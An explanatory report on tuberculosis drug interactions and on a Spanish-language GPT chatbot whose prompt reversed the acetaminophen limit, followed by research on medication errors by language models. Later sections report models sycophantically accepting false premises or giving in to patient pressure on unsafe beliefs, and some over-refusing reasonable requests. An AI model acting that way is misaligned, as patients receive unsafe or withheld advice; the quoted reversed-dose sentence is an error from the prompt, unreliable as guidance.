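The FDA advises people on rifampicin to abstain from alcohol. The isoniazid warning is narrower and states that daily drinking raises the risk of hepatitis. Alcohol itself injures liver cells, and regular drinking also raises levels of the enzyme CYP2E1, which may turn isoniazid's breakdown products into more harmful ones. Alcohol's effect is hard to isolate because heavy drinkers are also more likely to be malnourished or to have hepatitis C.

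Liu and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found that patients who drank had about twice the odds of liver injury (odds ratio 2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.57 to 2.72). If 5 in 100 non-drinkers had liver injury, about 10 in 100 drinkers would. The pooled figure doesn't give the risk for any particular amount of alcohol.

The London study comes closest to testing light drinking. Abbara and colleagues compared patients with and without liver injury. Among patients whose drinking staff had recorded, 16 of the 56 with liver injury drank any alcohol, compared with 12 of the 179 without it. After adjustment for age, sex and earlier liver tests, drinkers had about six times the odds of liver injury. Only one patient in this comparison drank more than 21 units a week, or about nine pints of ordinary beer.

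That result cannot support a claim that one beer multiplies the risk by six. The numbers are small, so the odds ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 15.1. Staff had no record of alcohol intake for 21 of the 77 patients with liver injury, and they may have questioned people with liver injury more closely about their drinking. The paper also classes nine of the full group of 105 as heavy drinkers, using a lower threshold for women, so some of the drinkers may not have been light drinkers.

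In a Ugandan study, by contrast, severe toxicity was less common among drinkers. *Safety and tolerability of isoniazid preventive therapy for tuberculosis* (Hahn, Ngabirano and colleagues, 2023) followed 301 people with HIV who took isoniazid, about two-thirds of whom had drunk alcohol in the previous three months. Severe toxicity occurred in 6.0% of the drinkers and 12.9% of those who had not drunk for a year, but moderate toxicity was more common among the drinkers (25.0% against 14.8%). The participants took isoniazid to prevent tuberculosis, without rifampicin or pyrazinamide. The researchers excluded anyone whose liver enzymes were more than twice the upper limit of normal and stopped the isoniazid as soon as they detected severe toxicity. The result is reassuring for drinkers with healthy livers who are closely monitored, but someone taking four drugs whose next check-up is a month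 away has less protection.

No one has established a safe amount of alcohol for people on tuberculosis treatment. The best advice is to drink none, especially in the first two months, when most liver injury begins. But avoiding alcohol doesn't remove the risk of liver injury. None of the seven patients with liver injury who died in the London study had a history of heavy drinking, so a chatbot should take nausea and dark urine seriously even if the patient never drinks.

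Someone who has already had a drink, or is going to have one anyway, should still take their tablets. The FDA warns against interrupting daily rifampicin, even by accident, because rare kidney reactions have followed when patients started again. The woman in Argentina who asked about skipping her tablets to toast with cider needed to be told that not drinking was safest, and that she should take the tablets either way. Someone who drinks every day, or finds it hard to stop, should tell the clinic, which can check their liver more often or change the drugs.

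Alcohol adds to another side effect of isoniazid, nerve damage. The body turns isoniazid into hydrazine and related substances, which bind to the active form of vitamin B6 and keep it from enzymes that nerves need. Tingling or numbness usually starts in the feet and hands. According to the isoniazid label, nerve damage is the drug's most common toxic effect and occurs most often in malnourished people and those already prone to it, such as people with alcoholism or diabetes.

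Vitamin B6 helps prevent this nerve damage. CDC recommends 25 to 50 mg a day for people at risk, who also include pregnant women and people with HIV or chronic kidney failure. It reports that experts advise 100 mg a day once nerve damage has begun. Too much vitamin B6 can also damage nerves, so patients shouldn't raise the dose themselves. The vitamin doesn't protect the liver, so it doesn't make drinking safe.

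### Antacids, painkillers and cold remedies

Patients with nausea may buy an antacid, which can reduce the absorption of their tuberculosis tablets. Antacids containing aluminium are the main concern. The FDA recommends taking rifampicin at least an hour before any antacid. Healthify's *Key points about isoniazid*, written for patients in New Zealand, recommends a two-hour gap between isoniazid and indigestion remedies, iron or calcium. Patients taking ethambutol should avoid aluminium antacids for four hours after the dose. Patients usually take all these drugs together in the first two months, so the simplest safe rule is to wait at least two hours after an antacid before taking the tablets, and four hours after the tablets before taking an antacid.

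Ibuprofen and similar painkillers, such as naproxen, have no well-established harmful interaction with the first-line drugs. The US labels for isoniazid and rifampicin don't list ibuprofen among their interactions, and it seldom injures the liver at ordinary doses. As usual, people with stomach ulcers, kidney disease or heart failure, those taking blood thinners and women in later pregnancy should not take it without medical advice. Rifampicin can occasionally lower the number of platelets, which help blood to clot, so a patient with unexplained bruising should avoid ibuprofen and call the clinic. New joint pain is also worth reporting, because pyrazinamide raises uric acid and can cause gout.

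Acetaminophen remains a reasonable choice within the lower limit for people on isoniazid or rifampicin, although FDA's advice to avoid "hepatotoxic medications" with rifampicin could be read as ruling it out. Liu and colleagues found that patients taking other drugs that can harm the liver had about 2.7 times the odds of liver injury. But they grouped very different medicines together, so this figure doesn't measure the risk from a few correct doses of acetaminophen.

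Common antihistamines for hay fever, such as loratadine and cetirizine, are usually safe with the first-line drugs, though rifampicin may make some antihistamines less effective. Older antihistamines cause drowsiness, which alcohol makes worse. A patient who wants an antihistamine for itching or a new rash should contact the clinic first, because these may be signs of a reaction to the tuberculosis drugs, and an antihistamine could hide them.

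Decongestants such as pseudoephedrine make nerve endings release noradrenaline, as tyramine does. Isoniazid blocks monoamine oxidase only weakly, so a serious interaction is unlikely, and the evidence for one is mostly theoretical. People with high blood pressure or heart disease should avoid these decongestants anyway. Combining isoniazid with dextromethorphan, a common cough suppressant, is also a theoretical concern, but there is little evidence of harm at ordinary doses.

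Cold and cough products are a risk because many contain acetaminophen and some syrups contain alcohol. A product with a single active ingredient is safer than a mixture for every symptom. A chatbot should also ask whether the cough is new or getting worse. FDA advises tuberculosis patients to seek medical help immediately if symptoms such as cough or fever worsen, and a cough medicine would only mask worsening symptoms.

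Advice on herbal remedies should be stricter. The FDA advises against taking them with rifampicin, and WHO asks patients on isoniazid to mention any they are taking. Some, including kava and concentrated green tea extract, can injure the liver. St John's wort, which people take for low mood, makes the body clear many drugs faster. A product may also contain ingredients missing from its label, so neither a chatbot nor a pharmacist can confirm from its name that it is safe. This advice covers remedies and supplements, not herbs in cooking or ordinary tea.

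### Rifampicin and hormonal contraceptives

By activating the pregnane X receptor, rifampicin affects many medicines besides isoniazid. The liver and gut make more enzymes and clear these medicines faster, so a normal dose may have too little benefit. According to the FDA label, rifampicin lowers total exposure to oxycodone, a strong painkiller, by 86% and to the sleeping pill zolpidem by 73%. Some people on stable doses of methadone have gone into withdrawal.

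Rifampicin lowers the levels of oestrogens and progestins, the hormones in contraceptive pills, so a woman who takes every pill on time can still become pregnant. The FDA recommends changing to a non-hormonal method during treatment. The CDC also suggests an alternative, such as a barrier method, and lists implants among the contraceptives that rifampicin affects. Condoms and copper intrauterine devices are non-hormonal.

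The FDA gives no percentage for the fall in these hormones and no pregnancy rate, so the size of the risk for one woman is uncertain. But the mechanism is well established, and the precaution is easy compared with an unplanned pregnancy during tuberculosis treatment. The precaution also applies to non-prescription pills, including the emergency pill levonorgestrel and, in the US, a daily progestin pill. A woman who needs emergency contraception while on rifampicin should contact a clinic the same day, which may be able to fit a copper IUD.

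Rifampicin can keep affecting other medicines for weeks after the last tablet. The FDA tells doctors to stop it four weeks before giving praziquantel, a drug for parasitic worms that rifampicin can reduce to undetectable levels. A similar delay is sensible before relying on the contraceptive pill again. Other medicines can become too strong during that time. One patient's doctors had raised the dose of the antidepressant nortriptyline to compensate for rifampicin. After rifampicin was stopped, the patient's blood levels of nortriptyline tripled into the toxic range.

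Isoniazid has the opposite effect on some drugs, slowing the clearance of the epilepsy medicines phenytoin and carbamazepine and the asthma drug theophylline. Rifampicin lowers theophylline levels by 20% to 40%, so a person taking theophylline with both tuberculosis drugs needs a blood test, because no general rule could predict the combined effect.

### When the drugs are for resistant tuberculosis

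If the bacteria resist rifampicin, patients need other drugs, and several of the answers about food, alcohol and non-prescription medicines change. One current six-month combination is bedaquiline, pretomanid, linezolid and moxifloxacin. A chatbot that answers as if every patient takes the first-line drugs will therefore sometimes give advice that doesn't apply to the patient asking.

Linezolid blocks monoamine oxidase more strongly than isoniazid does. Prescribing advice for linezolid limits tyramine to 100 mg per meal. A slice of aged cheese contains far less, but a big platter of aged cheese and cured meat with draught beer could come closer to the limit. Alcohol-free beer can also contain tyramine.

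Over-the-counter cold remedies are a greater concern with linezolid than with isoniazid. Pseudoephedrine can raise blood pressure sharply, and in healthy volunteers, taking it with linezolid raised blood pressure more than either drug did alone. Dextromethorphan increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger that is also broken down by monoamine oxidase, the enzyme linezolid blocks. Too much serotonin can cause agitation, tremor, fever and a racing heart. The evidence against taking dextromethorphan with linezolid is weaker than for pseudoephedrine and comes largely from other drugs that block monoamine oxidase, but a cough suppressant helps too little to justify the risk. Patients on linezolid should avoid both remedies unless their clinic agrees. Linezolid can also lower platelets, which makes ibuprofen a poorer choice.

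Moxifloxacin and levofloxacin are fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that bind to metals in the gut. The bound drug cannot easily pass into the blood, so an antacid containing aluminium or magnesium, or a tablet of iron, zinc or calcium, can waste much of a dose. Patients should take levofloxacin at least two hours before or after such a product, and moxifloxacin at least four hours before or eight hours after. This also matters for some people whose tuberculosis is not drug-resistant, because the newer four-month course includes moxifloxacin.

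Patients should take bedaquiline with a meal, because food roughly doubles the amount that the body absorbs. A chatbot that told them to take it on an empty stomach, as is advised for isoniazid, could cut the amount they absorb by about half. They should also avoid alcohol, because bedaquiline can injure the liver. Bedaquiline and moxifloxacin can both disturb the heart's rhythm, so patients should check before buying an older, sedating antihistamine or the diarrhoea medicine loperamide.

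### Short answers to common questions

These answers apply to adults without liver disease who are taking the standard first-line drugs, unless the question names another drug. Anyone with dark urine, yellow eyes or repeated vomiting should contact the clinic at once rather than rely on these answers.

| Patient's question | Correct short answer |
|---|---|
| Can I take my tablets with breakfast? | An empty stomach is best: one hour before food or two hours after. If you feel sick, a light snack is better than missing the dose. |
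| Can I eat cheese or pizza? | Yes. Keep aged cheese and cured meat to small portions, and avoid any food that has given you flushing or a headache. |
| Can I eat tuna? | Limit it, and eat it only if it has stayed cold. Other fresh fish is usually fine. |
| Can I have one beer? | No safe amount is known, so it is best to have none. If you do drink, still take your tablets. |
| Can I take an antacid? | Yes, but at least two hours before your tablets or four hours after them. |
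| Can I take acetaminophen? | Yes, up to 3 g in 24 hours from all products. The limit is lower if you weigh under 50 kg. |
| Can I take ibuprofen? | Usually, for a short time. Ask first if you have an ulcer, kidney or heart disease or unusual bruising, take blood thinners or are pregnant. |
| Can I take something for hay fever? | Usually. Call the clinic first if you have a new rash or itching. |
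| Can I take a cold or cough remedy? | Usually, but check it for acetaminophen and alcohol. Avoid decongestants if you have high blood pressure or heart disease. Report a worsening cough. |
| Can I take a herbal remedy? | No, not unless your clinic has checked it. |
| Will my contraceptive pill still work? | Not reliably. Use a non-hormonal method during treatment and for four weeks afterwards. |
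| I take linezolid. Can I use a cold remedy? | Not one with a decongestant or dextromethorphan, unless your clinic agrees. |
| I take levofloxacin or moxifloxacin. Can I take antacids, iron or calcium? | Yes, but keep them apart: two hours either side of levofloxacin. Take moxifloxacin four hours before them or eight hours after. |
| I take bedaquiline. Should I take it with food? | Yes, take it with a meal. |

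## A tuberculosis chatbot whose instructions reversed the acetaminophen limit

The sample answer with the missing "no" comes from the Spanish-language chatbot that Filienko and colleagues described in February 2025. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT models to draft replies, which treatment supporters in Argentina would read before sending anything to a patient.

The team had good reasons to try this. In 2023, treatment succeeded for only 52% of Argentine patients with new or relapsed tuberculosis, according to *User-Centered Refinement of a Digital Tool for Tuberculosis Treatment Support*. The team's phone app had improved treatment success in a trial, but its supporters had to send 3,879 messages, of which Roberti and colleagues classed 1,404 as reminders to file a report or check in. In *From Therapy to Treatment*, a master's thesis that includes the chatbot paper, Filienko (2025) expected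 drafted replies to speed up communication and reduce the mental strain on supporters. But a supporter who saves effort by reading less closely is also less likely to notice a wrong dose.

### Six versions of the chatbot

The team compared six versions, which differed in the text accompanying the patient's question. Two were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained instructions but no examples. One had instructions in English and the other in Spanish, but they weren't translations of each other. The English prompt included an instruction to follow tuberculosis treatment protocols, but not the protocols themselves. The Spanish prompt didn't mention protocols and put more emphasis on being supportive, so any difference between their results could come from the content as well as the language.

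The few-shot version had a much longer prompt in Spanish. It described the patients, listed common side effects to explain, and included an instruction to use "vos", the informal "you" of Argentine Spanish. It then gave several sample exchanges between a nurse and a patient, but the nurse in them used the formal "usted".

The RAG version had almost no instructions, to leave room for the retrieved passages. Its description of the model's role has its own language error. The Spanish word "partidario" means a follower or advocate, so the line literally describes a robot that is in favour of tuberculosis. The writer presumably meant a treatment supporter, and a capable model would probably infer that. The error matters mainly because it suggests that nobody had proofread the prompts closely.

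The last two versions combined the few-shot examples with retrieval, and the more elaborate one sorted the messages first. The sorting prompt had a model label each message 1 if it sought empathy or 0 if it sought information. A message counted as seeking empathy only if it expressed worry, anxiety or distress about the patient's health. The prompt included five labelled examples, and questions about whether painkillers are safe with tuberculosis drugs and whether vomiting is normal were both labelled 0.

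Patients often seek both comfort and facts in the same message, and a single digit cannot record both. If a patient writes that her headaches frighten her and asks how much acetaminophen she can take, the sorter might well output 1 and send her message to the comforting model, whose prompt contains no dose limits and no list of symptoms that need a doctor.

### The missing "no"

In the acetaminophen example, a patient asks whether they can take paracetamol with their other medicines. The sample reply is that they can take Tylenol and other pain medicines such as ibuprofen, followed by the reminder "debe tomar mas de 4 gramos de tylenol al dia" ("you must take more than 4 grams of Tylenol a day").

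In Spanish, putting "no" before a verb makes it negative. "No debe tomar más de 4 gramos" means "you must not take more than 4 grams", which is almost certainly what the writer intended. Without the "no", the sentence means "you must take more than 4 grams", which sets a minimum dose and no upper limit.

A patient who followed this advice literally with 500 mg tablets would need at least nine a day, or 4.5 g. That is 50% more than the 3 g limit in the Irish guidance for people on isoniazid or rifampicin. For the 40 kg woman in the Argentine trial, it would be nearly twice her weight-based limit of 2.4 g. She would exceed that limit every day she followed the advice, and patients find this kind of repeated overdose the hardest to recognise.

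Restoring the "no" would remove the worst of the danger, but the answer would still be wrong because 4 g is above the Irish limit for these patients. The reply also doesn't mention low body weight, liver disease or the acetaminophen in cold remedies. The patient asked about paracetamol, but the reply names Tylenol, a brand of the same drug. Someone who doesn't know this could take both.

Nobody has explained how the "no" went missing. The examples came from real conversations, so a supporter may have sent a patient the sentence without it. The sentence also lacks the accents on "más" and "día", as it might if someone had typed it in a hurry. But the placeholder "(Nombre)" stands where the patient's name would be, so someone edited the exchange before it went into the prompt and could have deleted the "no" by accident then.

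A nurse who knows the drug would probably recognise the sentence as a typing error, or might not notice the missing word at all. The patient is less likely to spot the error, because they asked without knowing whether the drug was safe. They also have reason to trust the sentence, since it comes from a health worker and begins with "remember".

### The other sample answers

The next example in the prompt has almost the same question, whether the patient can take paracetamol with these other tablets, but the reply is that they can drink coffee with these medicines. The Spanish verb "tomar" is used for both taking a tablet and drinking coffee, so someone probably pasted the paracetamol question over one about coffee by mistake.

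Coffee is fine for most people on the first-line drugs, so the reply is harmless as advice about coffee. But it appears below a question about acetaminophen, where it reads as a "yes" with no dose limit. The prompt therefore gives the model two answers to the same question, one with the limit reversed and one with no limit.

The approval of ibuprofen is right for most patients who need it for a few days, but it doesn't mention that some should ask first, such as those with stomach ulcers or kidney disease. The wording also approves "other" pain medicines in general. These include combination products that contain more acetaminophen, and oxycodone, which rifampicin makes much less effective.

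A third patient asks about hamburgers, and the sample reply says only that they can eat them during treatment. This is the best of the food and medicine examples, and it leaves out only the advice to eat them well before or after taking the tablets. The trial's messages contain a better model for such answers. Roberti and colleagues report that when an 18-year-old woman asked about energy drinks, her supporter allowed them in moderation and told her to watch for stomach problems.

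Two examples about side effects could do more harm than the ones about coffee and hamburgers. In one, a patient asks whether such dark urine is normal. The sample reply is that it is, because rifampicin commonly turns urine orange or brown, and that the patient should contact a doctor only if the urine turns red or contains blood. The reply includes no question about yellow eyes, nausea or loss of appetite, which would make liver injury a more likely cause.

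In the other, a patient has severe stomach pain and nausea. The nurse calls these very common side effects, asks about vomiting, and learns that the patient is vomiting a lot. The nurse rightly tells the patient to call the doctor, but also to try to keep taking the medicines for now. That contradicts CDC's stricter advice to stop the drugs at once when nausea is unexplained. If the liver is failing, each further dose of isoniazid and pyrazinamide may worsen the injury.

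The prompt's general instructions also play down serious side effects. They tell the model to explain nausea, changes in urine colour, rashes and vision problems, and to describe them as generally manageable and temporary. Vision problems don't belong in that group because ethambutol can damage the optic nerve, sometimes permanently. A patient whose sight becomes blurred should contact the clinic immediately. The instructions include advice for treating mild effects at home but no rule for recognising more serious ones. The model has to infer that from the examples, which are unreliable on this point.

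### What the experts' scores measured

Clinicians on the team wrote ten questions that patients typically ask, and three clinical experts judged the replies. The medical accuracy scores came from five of these questions, which asked about orange or red urine, night sweats that continue after treatment starts, the safety of painkillers and similar medicines, weeks of nausea, and forgotten doses.

The three versions with few-shot examples scored highest, even though the printed examples include the reversed limit. The few-shot version scored 4.4, and the two that combined few-shot examples with RAG scored 4.0 and 4.2. The two zero-shot versions scored 3.4 and 3.6, and RAG alone scored 3.2.

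The scores don't show that the experts approved an instruction to exceed 4 g. The test question asked about painkillers, fever medicines and allergy medicines together, so a model could answer reasonably without mentioning a dose. It could also have ignored the faulty example and given the correct limit from its training. Either seems more likely than three clinicians overlooking an instruction to take too much acetaminophen, although the scores can't rule that out.

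An average over five questions can hide one very bad answer. If marks run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), a version with four perfect answers and the lowest mark for painkillers would average (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 4.2. That equals the average of the better combined version and is higher than that of either zero-shot version. The few-shot version averaged 4.4, so the three experts could not all have given its painkiller answer a 1, but they could all have given it a 2 if its other answers were perfect.

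Small differences mean little for the same reason. If the experts' marks for each question are averaged first, the gap between 4.2 and 4.4 amounts to one point on one question. The few-shot version and RAG alone differ by 1.2, or six points over the five questions, which is harder to dismiss. But five questions are too few to show how either version would handle the hundreds of different things patients ask.

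The few-shot version also had an advantage on this test because its prompt already contained sample answers about urine colour, painkillers and nausea, three of the five subjects on which the experts scored accuracy. Higher marks on those subjects may be due only to those samples. The sorting step had similar help, because one of its five labelled examples matches the test's painkiller question almost word for word. A fairer test would have used questions on subjects the examples didn't cover, such as alcohol, antacids or contraceptives.

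The team scored empathy separately, on four questions. Two were slightly different wordings of the same question, about nausea that had not improved after weeks of treatment. A reply to either could score high on empathy even if the chatbot didn't ask about dark urine or yellow eyes.

### The painkiller question and the missing rash question

RAG alone did worst. For example, it gave an overcautious reply about painkillers after retrieving a warning that all tuberculosis drugs can harm the liver. That warning was too broad, since the CDC does not list ethambutol as a cause of liver harm, and it didn't cover which painkillers the patient could take.

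The prompt made this error more likely. It contains an instruction to answer using the information that follows, but none for what to do if that information doesn't answer the question, such as asking which painkiller the patient means or passing the question to the supporter. A model that follows the prompt closely will try to answer from whatever the search returns. The search also used the recent conversation as well as the patient's latest question, so an earlier message about side effects could have brought in passages about toxicity.

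The database contained conversations between doctors and patients as well as official documents. In a privacy test, the researchers entered a short, ordinary phrase that appeared in one of these conversations, and the model reproduced more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words) from it, including the doctor's name. An error in an old message could therefore reach the model through retrieval, even if someone had corrected the few-shot examples.

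The team used the models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has a filter that blocks content it classes as inappropriate. The filter affected two of the ten questions, though neither is offensive. For some or all versions, it rejected a question about whether to take all the tablets together or spread them over the day. It also tended to reject a message from a patient with itchy red spots all over their body who wanted to know what to do. The team excluded both from the evaluation so that every version would be scored on the same questions.

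That decision made the comparison fairer, but it removed one of the questions that mattered most for safety. A widespread itchy rash can be an allergic reaction to the tuberculosis drugs, and some of these reactions quickly become dangerous. Someone needs to ask the patient about fever, blisters, a swollen face and trouble breathing. A chatbot that returned nothing would leave the patient waiting, and the published accuracy scores do not include this failure.

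In the Argentine trial, a human supporter handled a similar message from a 26-year-old woman who reported small, itchy welts on her legs. Roberti and colleagues quote the supporter asking whether the welts covered one area or both legs, then requesting a photograph. The supporter judged the rash to be a local skin reaction and told her to report any spread. Asking first was much better than refusing to answer. But the quoted exchange includes no question about her breathing or facial swelling, and the supporter described the rash as limited to the area around her knees after she had said it was mostly above them. People who review a chatbot's drafts will sometimes make similar mistakes.

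### What the published prompt can and cannot establish

Filienko and colleagues do not discuss the missing "no" and report no reply that repeats it, so there is no evidence that this chatbot told a patient to take more than 4 g of acetaminophen. A draft with that error would also have had to pass a treatment supporter's review before reaching a patient.

The prompt printed in the paper may differ from the one the team ran. Someone could have dropped the word while preparing the appendix, in which case the models never received the reversed limit. The models also did not always receive the printed wording, because in some tests the team randomly changed words in the examples to protect patients' privacy. Strong protection turned the examples into strings of unrelated words that no longer helped the model, while weak protection left them readable.

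Filienko's thesis reprints the paper as a chapter, with the erroneous sentence unchanged and the coffee and hamburger answers beside it. The reprint is weak evidence about what the models received, because it probably copies the same file. In December 2025 the paper's public record still listed only the original version of 28 February, with no correction.

Even under the most innocent explanation, the case shows how easily people can miss such an error. The prompt takes only a few minutes to read, and the team included clinicians and Spanish speakers. But the paper doesn't indicate that anyone checked every line of the prompt for medical accuracy, which is a different task from rating the chatbot's replies.

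### Later work on the chatbot

In July 2025 the team, Roberti and colleagues, recommended exploring an AI "virtual" supporter because patients had asked for help at any hour. It would be most useful at night and at weekends, when no supporter is at work to read its drafts. If it replied directly at those times, an error in its prompt could reach the patient unchecked.

UW School of Nursing's *Advancing Person-Centered Tuberculosis Care with AI*, the team's later account of the project, reports that tuberculosis experts found the chatbots accurate and helpful with common questions. It lists the technical language as needing improvement, along with the explanation of how active tuberculosis differs from latent infection, in which a person carries the bacteria without being ill. It doesn't mention acetaminophen or errors in the prompt. The team was adding lessons on managing stress and communicating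 with health workers, and planned another round of expert evaluation.

A 2026 case study, *Care Is Not a Style Transfer Task*, examines expert evaluations of a Spanish-language tuberculosis chatbot. The paper's summary does not identify it as the one the team built. That chatbot also scored well on standard measures such as accuracy and safety, but in written comments the experts criticized it for giving advice before exploring the patient's situation, using language that patients might not understand, and offering impractical guidance. With acetaminophen, advising too soon could mean giving a daily limit before asking about the patient's weight, other medicines and any liver disease.

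## Why language models give wrong medication advice

A chatbot may give a patient the wrong acetaminophen limit even if its model answers a plain question about it correctly. The reply depends on the whole prompt, and an error or omission in any part of it can override what the model learned in training.

### Copying errors from the prompt

A model given the tuberculosis prompt would almost certainly have been trained on many examples of the correct acetaminophen instruction. But the sample answer in the prompt reversed the limit, which made the model more likely to give the reversed instruction. This tendency to imitate the prompt also makes few-shot examples and retrieved passages useful when they are correct.

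In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often false context changes a model's answer. They added one plausible but false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions, most of them from exams. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On questions that a model had first answered correctly, the false sentence led to a wrong answer 51.5% of the time.

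Claims that sounded like rules misled models most often. Invented exceptions worked 64.1% of the time and false thresholds and reference values 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for striking but irrelevant details. A daily acetaminophen limit is a threshold, so the reversed sentence is one of the more dangerous types of claim.

Claims also succeeded more often when they were attributed to a guideline or clinical document (69.5% of the time) or given no source (65.2%) than when they were attributed to the patient (18.5%). Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in a separate test of 20 models, mistakes in doctors' discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. The tuberculosis prompt presents the reversed limit as a nurse's reply, which probably gives it more weight than a patient's remark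 would have.

A false claim can mislead a language model even without supporting evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of the same questions to compare invented clinical evidence with a bare assertion that a particular option was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21% of cases after the invented evidence and 49% after the bare assertion. The sample answer about Tylenol is also a bare assertion, since it gives a number without a reason.

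Errors of this kind are hard to spot in the finished reply. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies didn't mention the assertion, and 61% of those gave the wrong option, so about 53% of all the replies (0.87 × 0.61) were wrong and gave no sign of where the error came from. A treatment supporter reading a draft with the wrong limit would also struggle to spot the error unless they knew the right limit.

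These experiments probably overstate the risk from one bad example in a chatbot's prompt. The researchers wrote each false sentence to support a wrong answer to that question, whereas a sample conversation is about someone else. The correct acetaminophen limit is also more familiar than most exam facts. When Zhou and colleagues gave a true statement for the correct option and false ones for all the others, the failure rate dropped to 18.7%. But the tuberculosis prompt didn't include the correct limit alongside the reversed one.

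### Misreading "not"

Models also make mistakes when the negative word is present. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negative one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both recent commercial models.

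The researchers then traced the effect of the negative word through several smaller models. It weakened the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", and strengthened other answers of the same type, such as "Paris". The models did not first identify Madrid and then exclude it. The more confident a model had been in the original answer, the more likely it was to repeat it, because the weakening could not overcome strong enough support for that answer.

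If a patient asks which painkiller they should not take with isoniazid, a model that misses the "not" could name the painkiller that doctors usually recommend. The questions used to test for this failure are odder than most that patients ask, though, and a model may do better with a familiar warning such as "do not exceed".

Language models can also misread negative statements in medical documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, on written clinical guidelines. The model answered 56.3% of questions correctly overall, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "No". In one case, the guideline stated that a treatment "provides no added benefit", but the model answered that it did provide one. A model could similarly misread a retrieved passage stating that ibuprofen has no well-established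 interaction with isoniazid, and warn of an interaction.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly between statements with a negative prefix and statements with the word "not", even though the meaning was identical. A model could therefore handle "unsafe" and "not safe" differently.

The missing "no" in the tuberculosis prompt is a separate problem, because even a model that read the sentence correctly would find an instruction to exceed 4 g. A model that tended to miss negatives might treat the faulty sentence as the usual warning. But the same weakness makes restoring the "no" an unreliable fix, because the model could still miss it. "The maximum is 3 g a day" would be safer, since losing any one word from it could not turn the limit into a minimum.

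### One limit for every patient

Most writing about acetaminophen is for the general public, so a model is likely to give 4 g as the daily maximum when someone asks how much they can take. If the message doesn't mention isoniazid, a low body weight or a cold remedy, nothing in the prompt makes a lower figure more likely. The model could ask about these, but training that rewards complete and helpful answers may make it more likely to answer immediately.

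For example, a cold remedy that supplies 2.6 g of acetaminophen a day uses up almost all of the 2.7 g daily limit for a 45 kg woman on isoniazid. If she reads in a chatbot's answer that adults can take up to 4 g a day, and takes that much in tablets as well, her total will be 6.6 g, almost two and a half times her limit.

There is less experimental evidence for this cause than for copied errors. The closest evidence comes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which built a test from mistakes that models had made in simulated medical conversations and that medical experts had confirmed. The test included 34 questions about explaining medicines and warning patients about them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 12 leading models and answered 18 correctly. The questions are harder than average because earlier models had failed them, so the results don't show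 how often chatbots get medication warnings wrong in general. They also don't show how many of the mistakes came from failing to ask about the patient.

### Agreeing with a false premise

Models sometimes accept an error in the user's question. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, called sycophancy, probably comes in part from training that rewards replies people find helpful. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The two are the same drug, so any answer that explains the difference is false. A patient who believed such an answer might take 1 g of each four times a day, for a daily total of 8 g of acetaminophen.

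The researchers tested five models with requests of this kind about 50 drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and Llama 3 70B rejected 21. The same models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in the team's earlier work, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result.

Small changes to the prompt helped a lot. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. But a developer can't write a reminder for every false premise a patient might include in a question.

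Further training worked more broadly. After training on 300 examples of illogical requests and suitable refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 such requests in a new test about cancer drugs, up from 12. It gave the correct reason in 79 cases. However, it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, so the training may also have made it needlessly cautious.

Newer models do better when a false belief appears in a patient's first message, but many agree with it if the patient insists. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations, each with five user messages. The first message contained an unsafe belief. In the next four, the user cited personal experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demanded agreement. Models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message, 58.5% after the appeal to personal experience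 and 75.7% after the final demand.

One case involves taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, gave safe answers to the first three messages, then agreed with the user when they cited outside evidence. It had been instructed to ignore the user's opinions and corrections. Across all the models, such instructions reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%.

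Many of the unsafe replies contained warnings, so a reviewer who looked only for a warning would judge them safe. A reply might mention liver damage and recommend a doctor, then explain how far apart to take the two products. Joy and Farhan counted such replies as unsafe because the patient could still follow the instructions.

GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies, though half of its conversations contained at least one such reply. The figures could be lower for real patients, who might accept a good explanation. The users in the test kept pushing even after one because their messages were scripted in advance.

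Patients' claims had an 18.5% success rate in the study by Zhou and colleagues. This may differ from the results above because their test added one sentence to an exam question, while Joy and Farhan's users argued over several messages. The difference suggests that a patient's persistence is more dangerous than a single mistaken remark. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) similarly separates false claims in the opening question from those a user raises after a correct answer, across 1.2 million trials.

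A model that resists pressure from patients in one situation may not resist it in another. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for unnecessary care. GPT-5 never agreed to requests for opioids or antibiotics, but it agreed to a brain scan for a headache in 52% of encounters. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a patient's request for extra acetaminophen may still agree when she says her nausea can wait.

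### Different names for the same drug

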